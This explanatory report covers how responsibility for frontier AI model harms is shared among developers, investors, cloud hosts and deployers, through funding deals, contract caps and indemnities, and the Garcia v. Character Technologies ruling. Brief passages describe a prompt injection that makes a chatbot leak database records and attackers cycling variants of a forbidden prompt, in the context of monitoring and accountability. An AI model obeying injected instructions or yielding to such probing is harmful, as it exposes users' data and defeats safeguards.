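# Responsibility for Frontier Model Behavior among Developers, Investors and Cloud Hosts

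## Which firms fund, build, host and sell a frontier model, and what does each control?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. Training one and running it for millions of users takes more computers and money than most young companies have, so several firms usually share the work. One company designs and trains the model. Others invest money or rent out data centers, and a cloud company often sells the finished model to businesses alongside its own services. When the model causes harm, for example when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or an AI agent breaks into a computer network, courts, regulators and the public each decide in their own way which firm is responsible. They do not always pick the same firm, and the firms' contracts may assign responsibility differently.

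### The roles

The *developer* trains a model and decides how to test and release it. An *investor* funds the developer through shares, loans or convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares). A *cloud host* rents out the computers on which the model trains or runs, and a *distributor* sells access to a model that another firm made. The *deployer* uses the model in a product or task. A bank that builds a customer-service assistant on Claude is a deployer, and so is a lawyer who uses Claude to draft contracts.

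One firm may hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which runs a research lab, provides models to other firms and deploys its own chatbot. Amazon invests in Anthropic, hosts Claude and resells it.

How firms divide these roles affects who can fix a fault. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) compares systems that a firm builds in-house, systems that a supplier builds to order, and systems that call another company's model through an API, a programming interface between two pieces of software. A firm that built everything itself can trace and repair a fault. A small business that uses the model through an API may be the first to see the harm but, Brown warned, may lack the power, access or capability to deal with it. It needs information from firms further up the supply chain and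 a way to report problems to them.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose a pharmacy chain buys access to a model through a cloud marketplace and builds a chatbot that answers questions about doses. The chatbot confuses milligrams with micrograms, and a customer falls ill. The developer had released the model even though its testers had seen this error.

*Causal responsibility* belongs to everyone whose conduct contributed to the injury, including the developer, the distributor, the pharmacy and the cloud host, whose machines computed the answer. *Moral responsibility* is a matter of blame and depends on what each firm knew and could have done. Here most of it lies with the developer, some perhaps with the pharmacy if it skipped its own tests, and very little with the host. *Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The pharmacy may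 owe a health regulator an explanation even if its staff did nothing wrong. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or to bear a penalty. A court might hold the pharmacy liable because it dealt with the customer, and a contract might then require the developer to reimburse it.

### Who funds, hosts and sells Claude

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it sold shares to the public. It filed its prospectus in October 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed the following month, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

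Amazon has the most complicated relationship with Anthropic. It had invested $18 billion in the company by the October filing, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026), but its holdings are valued at far more. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon held $42.2 billion of convertible notes and $32 billion of nonvoting preferred stock at the end of March 2026. By September 30 the figures were $146.2 billion and $92.5 billion, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings. These values are estimates, and Anthropic carries the same notes at a lower figure, $130.5 billion. Amazon still records the gains as income. It reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the second quarter, mostly from Anthropic (Amazon, 2026).

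Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), through April 2036. It calls AWS its "primary cloud provider and training partner" in a funding announcement published by GIC, one of its investors. AWS also sells Claude to businesses through its Bedrock service. If Claude lost its customers' trust, Amazon could lose money on its investment in Anthropic and on its sales of Claude, and perhaps some of Anthropic's cloud spending too. Amazon therefore has reason both to care about safety and to want Claude on the market.

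Google holds the same roles while developing a direct competitor. It was expected to own 13.7% of Anthropic after the listing, and Amazon 14.7%, in shares that generally carry no vote, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), published before the final share price was set. Nolan reported that Google pledged up to $40 billion more in April, with $10 billion due immediately and the rest tied to milestones. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion for computing. It has promised at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, which agreed in late 2025 to invest $5 billion. Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) notes that Anthropic owes all three cloud companies their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it.

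SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, mainly rents computing capacity to Anthropic, but it is also a competitor. It bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. Three months later it agreed to rent Anthropic capacity in its Colossus and Colossus II data centers for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus II at the time, according to a passage of its prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) also reported. Further deals had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion by October, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The $567 billion figure in that headline is already out of date, since an amended filing puts Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion,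 according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

Some suppliers also act as lenders. The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, at 9 percent interest, in place of cash rent for equipment, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom defers the rent and adds the interest to the debt, rather than lending cash.

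Developers rely on cloud companies almost as much for sales as for computing power. Cloud marketplaces brought in 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026, EconoTimes reported. The marketplace bills the customer, collects the payment, takes a fee and passes the rest to the developer.

Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its cloud suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn details of its business that would help them compete. It has built software that moves work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and it plans to lease data centers of its own through outside partners, under a program called Anthropic Direct. Both steps make any single host easier to replace and weaken whatever influence that host has over Anthropic's conduct.

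### Two other arrangements

OpenAI began with a single dominant partner. Cen and colleagues found public documents linking it to Microsoft, including through investment, in all 48 months they covered. The press reports in their dataset put Microsoft's investment at more than $13 billion and OpenAI's additional purchases from Microsoft's cloud, announced in October 2025, at $250 billion. An early entry describes Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology as exclusive. By April 2026, one report described the partnership as "transactional, not exclusive", with Microsoft's access lasting until 2032, and another entry said OpenAI also served its models on Google Cloud. These journalists' summaries are a weaker guide to the terms than Anthropic's filed contracts, but they make it clear enough that OpenAI, like Anthropic, now uses several hosts and distributors.

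Google needs no such partners for Gemini. It trains the model, runs it on its own chips in its own data centers, sells it through its own cloud and builds it into its search engine. Google therefore doesn't need an outside host to agree to run Gemini or an outside distributor to list it. But it cannot blame another firm when its search engine gives a harmful answer, because it is the developer, host and deployer. When another business buys Gemini from Google Cloud and builds a product on it, that business is the deployer.

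### What each role can do about behavior

The table shows what a firm in each role can do in practice. Contracts often narrow these powers, and a firm with two roles has the powers of both.

| | Developer | Investor | Cloud host | Distributor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Chooses the data, methods and goals | No direct part | Supplies or withholds computers | No direct part | Can adapt the model where the developer allows it |
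| **Safety testing** | Tests with full access, before and after release | Can ask for results | Can test only if the developer grants access | Can test before listing the model | Can test the model inside its own product |
| **Release** | Decides when and in what form | Can press for speed or delay | Can decline to run the model | Decides whether to list it | Decides whether to adopt it |
| **Filtering** | Trains the model to refuse; screens requests on its own service | None | Little, if it only rents out machines | Can add filters on its platform | Can screen what its users send and receive |
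| **Monitoring of use** | Sees traffic on its own service, perhaps less of what distributors carry | None | Sees accounts and load, usually not content | Knows the buyer; may see content, depending on terms | Sees its own users |
| **Withdrawal of access** | Can suspend a customer or retire a model | None | Can end the rental | Can delist the model or cut off a buyer | Can stop using the model |
| **Supply of money** | Decides how much to spend on safety | Can withhold later payments | Can offer or refuse credit | Collects and passes on revenue | Can stop paying |

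Only the developer can change the model itself. A deployer has considerable control over one product, and a distributor that also runs the model on its platform has nearly as much, since it can screen requests and knows who is paying. Firms that only host or invest have less precise means of control. If SpaceX gave notice, for example, Anthropic would lose capacity for harmless and harmful uses alike, and it could try to move the work elsewhere during the 90-day notice period.

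Investors have power over funding, but the Anthropic contracts tie that power to conditions other than model behavior. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon's payments depend on units of computing capacity, according to Rijo's reading of the exhibits. Anthropic redacted the exact thresholds. If a revenue target affects safety at all, it does so by rewarding Anthropic for selling more of the model sooner.

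### How concentrated the supply chain is

If most models depend on a few firms, a duty placed on those firms would reach much of the industry, and their mistakes would affect much of it too. Cen and colleagues tried to measure this dependence. They started from 36 model developers, ran automated web searches for each month from November 2022, and had a language model extract every relationship from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organizations and 37,472 ties. The researchers checked 50 extracted relationships by hand and confirmed 45 in full. They could not check the sources for four others, and the remaining one had the wrong status.

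The best-connected tenth of companies held 80 percent of the ties. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every company has an equal share and 1 when one company has everything, was 0.835. Computing and hardware was the most concentrated part, at 0.881, followed by models at 0.873. In a network of 740 companies, computing and hardware was as concentrated as if it consisted of about 18 equal-sized firms.

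The paper also concludes that concentration is rising, but its evidence is mixed. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share fell during 2023 and have risen since, but the equivalent number of equal-sized firms has also grown, which suggests less concentration. Both can happen when many small firms join a growing network.

Cen and colleagues then looked for chokepoints by grouping the organizations into clusters with many ties in common. Anthropic fell into a cluster with Amazon, and OpenAI into one with Microsoft. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic had the most links outside their own clusters. In computing and hardware, Nvidia had 165 such links, and AMD, in second place, had 48. Cen and colleagues infer that the network is sensitive to the failure of these firms. That seems right for Nvidia, but a count of links doesn't show whether a customer could switch suppliers, and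 Anthropic has taken steps to be able to switch.

The figures count documented ties, not market share. A contract worth $1.25 billion a month counts the same in a month's total as a minor supply deal, and the authors expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. The search also favored English-language sources and companies connected to large developers. It missed private deals, and even securities filings are incomplete. Cape Fear Advisors counted eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that both sides named only four of them in their filings. Anthropic's prospectus does not mention the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

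## How do contracts divide responsibility among developer, host and customer?

If the pharmacy chain with the dosing chatbot buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, it has two contracts. Although AWS sends the bill, Anthropic is the seller of Claude, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, so the pharmacy accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. It also accepts the customer agreement of AWS (2026), which covers its cloud account. By contrast, AWS itself is the seller of Bedrock's Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops.

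Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaim responsibility for the cloud platforms that offer its models, and AWS gives no warranty for "third-party content", its category for models like Claude. If the pharmacy could not tell whether a fault lay in the model or in the hosting, it might have to pursue both firms separately. An American customer's dispute with Anthropic goes to an arbitrator in San Francisco, while its dispute with AWS goes to the American Arbitration Association.

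### Who sets the rules and who watches

Anthropic's usage policy binds the pharmacy and everyone who uses its chatbot. AWS also has an acceptable use policy and a Responsible AI Policy. The Responsible AI Policy bans uses such as intentional disinformation and applies to other companies' models as well as Amazon's. The pharmacy is responsible to AWS for what its patients do with the chatbot.

Anthropic and AWS can each suspend the pharmacy's access. Anthropic may do so if it reasonably believes that the pharmacy or one of its users is breaking the usage policy. AWS may do so as soon as it gives notice, if it reasonably determines that the pharmacy's use poses a security risk to anyone or could expose AWS or others to liability. AWS may also suspend a customer that ignores its questions about suspected abuse, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Neither contract obliges Anthropic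 or AWS to suspend access, even if the chatbot keeps giving dangerous dosing advice. The AWS agreement does, however, require the pharmacy to immediately suspend any user it knows is causing a breach.

The rules on who can read customers' prompts have changed twice in two years. Under the Bedrock terms in Anthropic (2024), the developer received usage figures and alerts about harmful content, but not the prompts or answers. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring hosts to keep Claude Fable 5's traffic for 30 days and allow human review, and AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary", as InfoQ (2026) reported. On September 1 AWS deleted the clause about sending this traffic to Anthropic, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes in companies' terms.

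For Fable 5 and its two successors, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its own staff now carry out the human review that Anthropic requires, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS does not share this content with Anthropic, though its service terms let it share other information about how customers use a model. Less capable Claude models, such as Opus 4.8, do not require retention.

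Anthropic wants the traffic kept because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one works. Anthropic looks for such patterns in its direct traffic, but on Bedrock it depends on AWS to find them. If an attacker split the attempts between Bedrock and Google's cloud, each host would hold part of the pattern and Anthropic would hold neither part. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company's real-time filters apply to all traffic, which gives it some protection against this.

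The table compares three ways of buying Claude Fable 5.2. In the second, Claude Platform on AWS, the customer pays through Amazon but Anthropic runs the service.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Claude Platform on AWS | Directly from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sends the bill** | AWS | AWS | Anthropic |
| **Keeps prompts and answers** | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| **Reviews flagged content** | AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic |
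| **May cut off access** | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic |

AWS monitors OpenAI's models on Bedrock less closely than Fable. For most OpenAI models, according to AWS, it keeps only the traffic that an automated classifier flags, for up to 30 days, and runs further automated checks on it. For Fable, it keeps all traffic, also for up to 30 days, and people may review what the classifier flags. A customer who switches developers within Bedrock therefore also changes how closely AWS monitors its traffic.

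### Warranties, caps and indemnities

Buying directly from Anthropic instead of through Bedrock changes who does the monitoring but not how Anthropic and its customer divide losses. The relevant clauses in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* match those that apply on Bedrock. Bedrock customers also have a second set of clauses, from AWS.

Anthropic makes almost no warranties, which are promises about the quality of what a firm sells. It supplies the model and its answers "as is" and disclaims any promise that they are accurate or fit for the buyer's purpose. The customer must judge whether an answer suits its use and whether a person should check it first, and must tell its own users to check factual statements before relying on them. The pharmacy would therefore struggle to sue Anthropic for breach of contract merely because Claude got a dose wrong.

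If the pharmacy has some other claim, for example that Anthropic was negligent, the liability cap limits recovery to the fees that the customer paid for Anthropic's services in the previous 12 months. Anthropic also owes nothing for "consequential" losses such as lost profits. Both limits apply to claims over negligence and defective products, as far as the law allows, and they also protect the customer if Anthropic sues. For beta services, which Anthropic offers before they are ready for general use, the cap is $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

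AWS has a similar cap, based on what the customer paid it over 12 months for the services that caused the loss. It is unclear whether the Claude fees that AWS collects on Anthropic's behalf would count toward this cap. If they do not, AWS's cap could be far lower than Anthropic's.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses when a third party sues. Anthropic's indemnity on Bedrock covers only intellectual property claims. If a publisher sues the pharmacy because Claude reproduced the publisher's text, Anthropic will defend the case and pay the judgment, and the cap does not apply. The indemnity does not cover a patient's lawsuit over an injury or a leak of medical records.

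Even for intellectual property, the promise does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's own data, from changes the customer made, or from combining Claude with technology that Anthropic did not supply. The last exception could matter a good deal, because nearly every product built on Claude combines it with other technology. The AWS service terms (2026) include an indemnity for copyright and similar claims over AI output, but it covers only listed Amazon services, such as the Nova models, and not Claude.

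The customer also indemnifies Anthropic, and more broadly. Anthropic's customers must defend it against third-party claims "related to" their inputs or their users' inputs, and against claims related to use that breaks its policies. A patient's question about a dose is an input, so Anthropic could argue that a lawsuit over the answer relates to it. A court might prefer a narrower reading, limited to complaints about the input itself, such as a privacy claim over data that the pharmacy uploaded. Under the broad reading, the customer would be responsible for nearly every dispute about an answer, and the separate clause about policy breaches would add little. The customer does not have to pay to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, willful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement, but these exceptions do not include ordinary negligence.

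AWS asks more of its customers, who must cover any third-party claim concerning their use of its services, whether or not they broke a rule, and must pay for the hours AWS employees spend answering related subpoenas. For customers in the European Union, where the law limits how far a firm can exclude liability, AWS gives up this protection to the extent that its own gross negligence or willful misconduct caused the loss. The indemnity also protects AWS's "licensors", but it is debatable whether Anthropic is one, since it sells Claude on Bedrock under its own contract.

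### A $20 million claim

Suppose the pharmacy is American and pays $1 million a year for Claude. The chatbot gives wrong doses that injure several patients, and a court awards them $20 million. The table shows who would pay, depending on whom the patients sue, and adds a copyright claim of the same size for comparison. It leaves out insurance, legal fees and any claim by the pharmacy against AWS, which would have to overcome AWS's own disclaimer and cap.

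| Claim | Pays first | Can recover under the contracts | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients sue the pharmacy | Pharmacy | At most $1 million from Anthropic, perhaps nothing | Pharmacy: $19–20 million. Anthropic: $0–1 million |
| Patients sue Anthropic, and the pharmacy's indemnity applies | Anthropic | All of it from the pharmacy | Pharmacy: $20 million |
| Patients sue Anthropic, and the indemnity does not apply | Anthropic | At most $1 million from the pharmacy, perhaps nothing | Anthropic: $19–20 million. Pharmacy: $0–1 million |
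| Patients sue AWS over the pharmacy's use of Bedrock | AWS | All of it from the pharmacy | Pharmacy: $20 million |
| A publisher sues the pharmacy over text that Claude copied | Anthropic | Nothing, unless an exception applies | Anthropic: $20 million |

In the first case the pharmacy would have to prove that Anthropic was at fault, perhaps by showing that its testers had seen the error before release. Anthropic could then argue that the money the pharmacy paid to patients is a consequential loss, for which Anthropic owes nothing. If the pharmacy won that argument as well, it would collect $1 million, or 5 percent of what it had paid. Because the cap depends on fees, the figure would be the same whether Anthropic was mostly or only slightly to blame.

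The second and third cases differ only in how a court reads "related to" in the indemnity, and roughly $20 million depends on that reading. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so a customer that pays $1 million a year can owe any amount.

An indemnity is also limited by what the firm giving it can pay. If the pharmacy could raise only $5 million, Anthropic would bear the other $15 million in the second case. In the first case, the patients would not recover that $15 million unless they could also win against Anthropic or AWS.

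### Why the terms do not bind the patients

A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it, and the patients never accepted Anthropic's cap or its arbitration clause. They can sue any of the three firms for their whole loss if negligence or product liability law makes that firm liable to them. The caps and indemnities determine how the firms divide the cost only after the patients have been paid.

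People who aren't parties to these contracts can't use them to their own advantage. AWS states that its agreement gives no rights to outsiders, except the people its indemnity protects. A patient whose pharmacy records leaked could not sue AWS for breaking its promise to the pharmacy to take reasonable security measures, and would need another legal ground.

The contracts may still affect the patients' case indirectly. Anthropic requires the pharmacy to warn users that answers may be wrong, and either firm could point to that warning in court. Patients might also have to accept terms of use before using the chatbot. Those terms would be a separate contract, and a court would have to decide whether the pharmacy could use them to limit its liability for an injury.

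### The shared responsibility model

Caps and indemnities determine who pays after something goes wrong. Cloud companies use what they call the shared responsibility model to decide who should prevent it. In its basic form, the host secures the buildings, machines and network, and the customer secures its own accounts, data and settings. AI adds a third firm, the model's developer, which this split does not cover.

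The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, tried to assign responsibility for model behavior in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026). CoSAI (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Cisco and IBM among the contributors. The group wanted to end familiar disputes in which the developer blames the customer's settings, the host blames the customer, and the customer's programmers blame the model. It cites Air Canada, which had to pay a passenger $812.02 after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement fares. The airline argued unsuccessfully that the chatbot was a separate entity. According to CoSAI, nobody at the airline had been clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise.

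The framework divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Each component within a layer should have exactly one accountable party, although others may do some of the work or support it. The coalition's main example is a prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into the text a model reads. Here the attack makes a company's chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The coalition divides the failure as follows:

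- The developer is accountable for the model's weakness to such attacks and for documenting it.
- The cloud platform is accountable for isolating customers from one another, which limits the damage.
- The application's programmers are accountable for checking inputs and restricting what the chatbot can reach.
- The company that deploys the chatbot is accountable for classifying its data and for having a plan to respond.

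The division of responsibility changes as an AI system acts more independently. When a person starts each action, the user's organization is accountable. When the system carries out plans that a person approves or supervises, the application developer is accountable. At the two highest levels of autonomy, where people step in only for exceptions or review the work afterwards, the application developer shares accountability with the firm that supplies the agent software. This sharing is hard to reconcile with the rule of one accountable party, and it applies where mistakes could do the most damage.

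The framework also fits poorly with the contracts. The coalition makes the developer accountable for content filtering and gives the cloud platform a supporting role. On Bedrock, however, AWS reviews Fable's traffic, which Anthropic does not see. If AWS's reviewers missed an attack, Anthropic would be accountable for a check it could not carry out. If a weakness in Claude let a prompt injection succeed, the framework would hold Anthropic accountable for that weakness, but Anthropic's standard terms would limit what it owed the customer to a year's fees.

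CoSAI recommends that companies using the most independent agents demand contract clauses that hold suppliers accountable for the agents' decisions. Anthropic's standard terms contain no such clause, so a customer would have to negotiate one.

The framework leaves several gaps. When all four parties in the prompt-injection example have failed, it identifies what each should fix but has no rule for dividing the victims' losses. Its eight roles include data suppliers and users of the finished product, but not bystanders or investors, whose agreements with developers are separate contracts. It is voluntary, so a firm that neglects its tasks faces no penalty unless a contract or a law imposes one. Most of its assignments also assume that the customer is trying to prevent harm. For example, it makes the organization accountable for monitoring employees' use of AI tools, which is sensible for a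 hospital but useless if the organization is the attacker.

### The case for and against these contracts

The main argument for the standard terms is that they let firms set prices and give each task to whoever can do it best. Anthropic sells the same model to a pharmacy and to a company that drafts advertisements. The pharmacy can judge more easily than Anthropic how dangerous a wrong answer would be in its product, and it can have a pharmacist check doses or buy insurance. If Anthropic accepted unlimited liability to every customer, it would have to raise its prices to cover the riskiest uses, and the advertising company would help pay for the pharmacy's accidents. With a cap on liability, Anthropic can charge for the amount of computing a customer uses and leave the remaining risk to the customer.

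The intellectual-property indemnity follows the same logic in the other direction, with Anthropic taking the risk because it knows what it trained Claude on and the pharmacy can't find out. Anthropic also knows more than its customers about errors that its testers found before release, and only Anthropic can retrain the model. The principle that best justifies these contracts is that risk should fall on the firm that knows about it and can reduce it. The contracts depart from that principle on known defects, since Anthropic ought to bear more of the cost of those than a year's fees.

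Bargaining power is a more likely explanation. A small customer accepts the terms by using the service. AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect at once, and Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice. Both firms rule out class actions, so customers with the same complaint cannot combine their claims. Large customers may get better terms, since Anthropic accepts amendments that both sides sign, but these agreements are usually confidential. The published terms are therefore better evidence of what small firms accept than of what a bank or government agency gets.

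Patients have more reason to care whether anyone can pay them than whether the contract is fair to the firms. Anthropic and the pharmacy can agree on a price for the risk that passes between them, but the patients take no part in the negotiation, and neither firm has a commercial reason to include losses that the patients will never recover. A contract that leaves most of the cost with a small deployer may suit both firms and still leave the patients with a defendant that cannot pay. It then matters to the patients whether they can also win against the developer or the host.

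## When can courts hold a cloud host or an investor liable for a model's behavior?

The patients injured by the dosing chatbot can most obviously sue the pharmacy that served them and Anthropic, which trained Claude, the underlying model. AWS and Anthropic's investors are harder to hold liable, because they neither dealt with the patients nor decided how Claude answers questions about doses.

American courts can hold a supplier liable on two main grounds. They can treat it as a component-part manufacturer, a firm that supplied part of a defective product, or they can find that it aided and abetted a wrong by knowingly giving substantial help. Investors start with more protection because shareholders do not normally have to pay a company's debts.

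In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let claims against Google go forward under both supplier theories, but the case settled before anyone tested the evidence.

### Google's four roles in Character.AI

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. He grew attached to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character, and in February 2024 he took his own life moments after exchanging messages with it. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

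The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a valid claim. In her order of May 21, 2025, Conway therefore did not decide whether Google had done what Garcia alleged.

According to Garcia, the technology came from Google, where Shazeer and De Freitas had worked as engineers on LaMDA, a conversational language model. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. Garcia alleged that they began work on their startup while still at Google and that Character.AI's underlying model was "invented and initially built" there. They left in November 2021 and launched the app about a year later.

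Google became the startup's cloud supplier and an investor in May 2023, when it agreed to provide computing power, including its own AI chips, in exchange for a convertible note. In August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal for a nonexclusive license to the startup's model, rehired both founders and gave up the note.

A firm can only have contributed to a death through what it did beforehand, and the license came more than five months after Sewell died. Garcia instead used the license to suggest a motive, alleging that the founders had set up a separate company to get around Google's safety rules and protect its brand. Conway did not treat the note as a ground for liability either. She relied on where the technology came from, what Google knew about it and what its cloud division supplied.

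### The component-part claim

Under Florida law, the maker of a component can be liable for a finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, like a brake pad that cracks. The maker can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, and the integration made the product defective. For example, a company that helps a carmaker fit sound brake pads to a car that is too heavy for them could be liable.

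Google replied that Character.AI contained none of Google's proprietary components and that Google had not been involved in any integration. Conway agreed that Google would not have supplied a component merely because the startup used technology, like LaMDA's, that Google had made public. She cited a case in which generic drug makers had copied the labels of brand-name drugs, and the court held that the brand-name companies had not supplied a component. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI, and Conway accepted this as an allegation that Google had supplied a component.

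Judge Conway relied on the cloud deal when considering whether Google had participated in the integration. Garcia alleged that Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips, and Conway thought this level of involvement supported the claim. She contrasted it with a case in which a manufacturer had designed car seats together with the carmaker Saturn. The court in that case held that joint design alone was not substantial participation, since most components are meant to work inside a larger product.

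This is the weakest step in Conway's reasoning. Garcia said that decisions about how the app presented the model to teenagers made it dangerous, and supplying the computers that run a model is different from making those decisions. The app had also been available for months before the May 2023 deal, so Google could have argued that the product did not need its chips to exist.

### The aiding-and-abetting claim

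To plead aiding and abetting, Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies committed a wrong, that Google actually knew of it, and that Google gave substantial assistance. The table shows which allegation met each requirement of the two theories.

| Theory | Requirement | Allegation that met it |
|---|---|---|
| **Component part** | Google supplied a part | It contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design |
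| | It substantially participated in the integration | It partnered with the startup and supplied chips the app could not do without |
| | The integration made the app defective | The model behaved too much like a person |
| | The defect caused the harm | Sewell read too much meaning into what the chatbots wrote |
| **Aiding and abetting** | Character Technologies committed a wrong | It distributed a defective app to the public |
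| | Google actually knew | Its employees had studied the dangers, and internal reports described LaMDA's defects |
| | Google gave substantial assistance | It supplied cloud services fitted to the startup's needs |

The company must have actual knowledge. Showing that it should have known, or even that it was reckless in not finding out, isn't enough. Florida's federal courts have developed this rule mostly in lawsuits against banks whose customers ran frauds. A bank doesn't have actual knowledge if it merely overlooks odd transactions, but it may if its own investigators have examined the account and found unusual activity, as an appeals court held in a case against Wells Fargo. Conway thought Google resembled Wells Fargo because its own employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's words.

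Google also argued that aiding and abetting could never apply to a defective product, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defect it knew nothing about. Conway disagreed because a plaintiff can still prove that a helper knew the product was defective, even if the manufacturer's liability does not depend on knowledge.

Courts judge whether help is substantial by looking at the kind of wrong, the amount and duration of the help, and the helper's presence, relationship to the wrongdoer, and state of mind. Routine business services do not count as substantial help. Google therefore needed to show that its cloud service was routine, and a recent Supreme Court decision supported its position.

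### Why *Twitter v. Taamneh* did not protect Google

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by letting it post and recruit on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that the group had used the platforms "just like everyone else" and that the companies' algorithms had recommended its posts like any other content.

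Conway distinguished Google's cloud service because it was available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had tailored it to Character Technologies' specific needs. She also noted how long Google had assisted Character Technologies and the close relationship between the two companies.

*Taamneh* concerned a federal antiterrorism law, while Garcia sued under Florida law, so Conway could draw on the decision but was not bound by it. Garcia also alleged a closer link between the help and the harm. The families in *Taamneh* could connect the platforms to the nightclub attack only through the group's general use of them, whereas Garcia alleged that Google's chips powered the model that was talking to Sewell. That closer link seems a better reason for treating the cases differently than the sophistication of Google's customers.

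Garcia's negligence claim survived too. In Florida, a company that creates a foreseeable risk to others owes them a duty of care if it can control that risk. Conway held that "Defendants" had created such a risk by releasing Character.AI, and did not consider Google separately. A company that only rented out computers could argue that it had released nothing and had no control over what the chatbots wrote.

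### How the case ended

Google and Character Technologies asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, and Conway refused in July 2025. She reasoned that the lawsuit would continue even if they won the appeal, and that the appeals court would have to examine the factual allegations, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

A court filing of January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, both founders and Google before trial (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The defendants also settled four other cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize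 the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

Google may have settled because it feared what its internal documents would show, or because a trial over a child's death would have hurt its finances and reputation more than a settlement. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much it paid, or whether it paid more or less than Character Technologies. Other courts may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it, and no appeals court reviewed it.

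### The objections to the ruling

The technology trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) supported Google's request for an immediate appeal. They argued that *Taamneh* requires a company to take part in a wrong "consciously and culpably", and that supplying a general business service is not enough. They thought the customization that impressed Conway consisted only of Character Technologies selecting and configuring tools from Google's public catalog, as every business customer does. If that counted as substantial assistance, they warned, the same theory would reach Microsoft's and Oracle's clouds, networks such as Cloudflare and Akamai that speed up websites, and the payment company Stripe. These firms can't review how thousands of customers use their services, and might respond by refusing riskier customers.

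The associations leave out the test's requirement of actual knowledge. Stripe has no internal research on whether one customer's chatbot endangers children, so a claim against it would fail on that requirement even if its service counted as substantial help. Conway's finding on knowledge depended on the host having employed the product's inventors and studied an earlier version of their model. Few cloud companies have that history with a customer.

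The brief's argument about customization is stronger. Every frontier developer is a sophisticated customer with special requirements. If serving such a customer distinguishes a host's service from Twitter's, nearly every host of a frontier model gives substantial assistance and can avoid liability only if it lacks the required knowledge.

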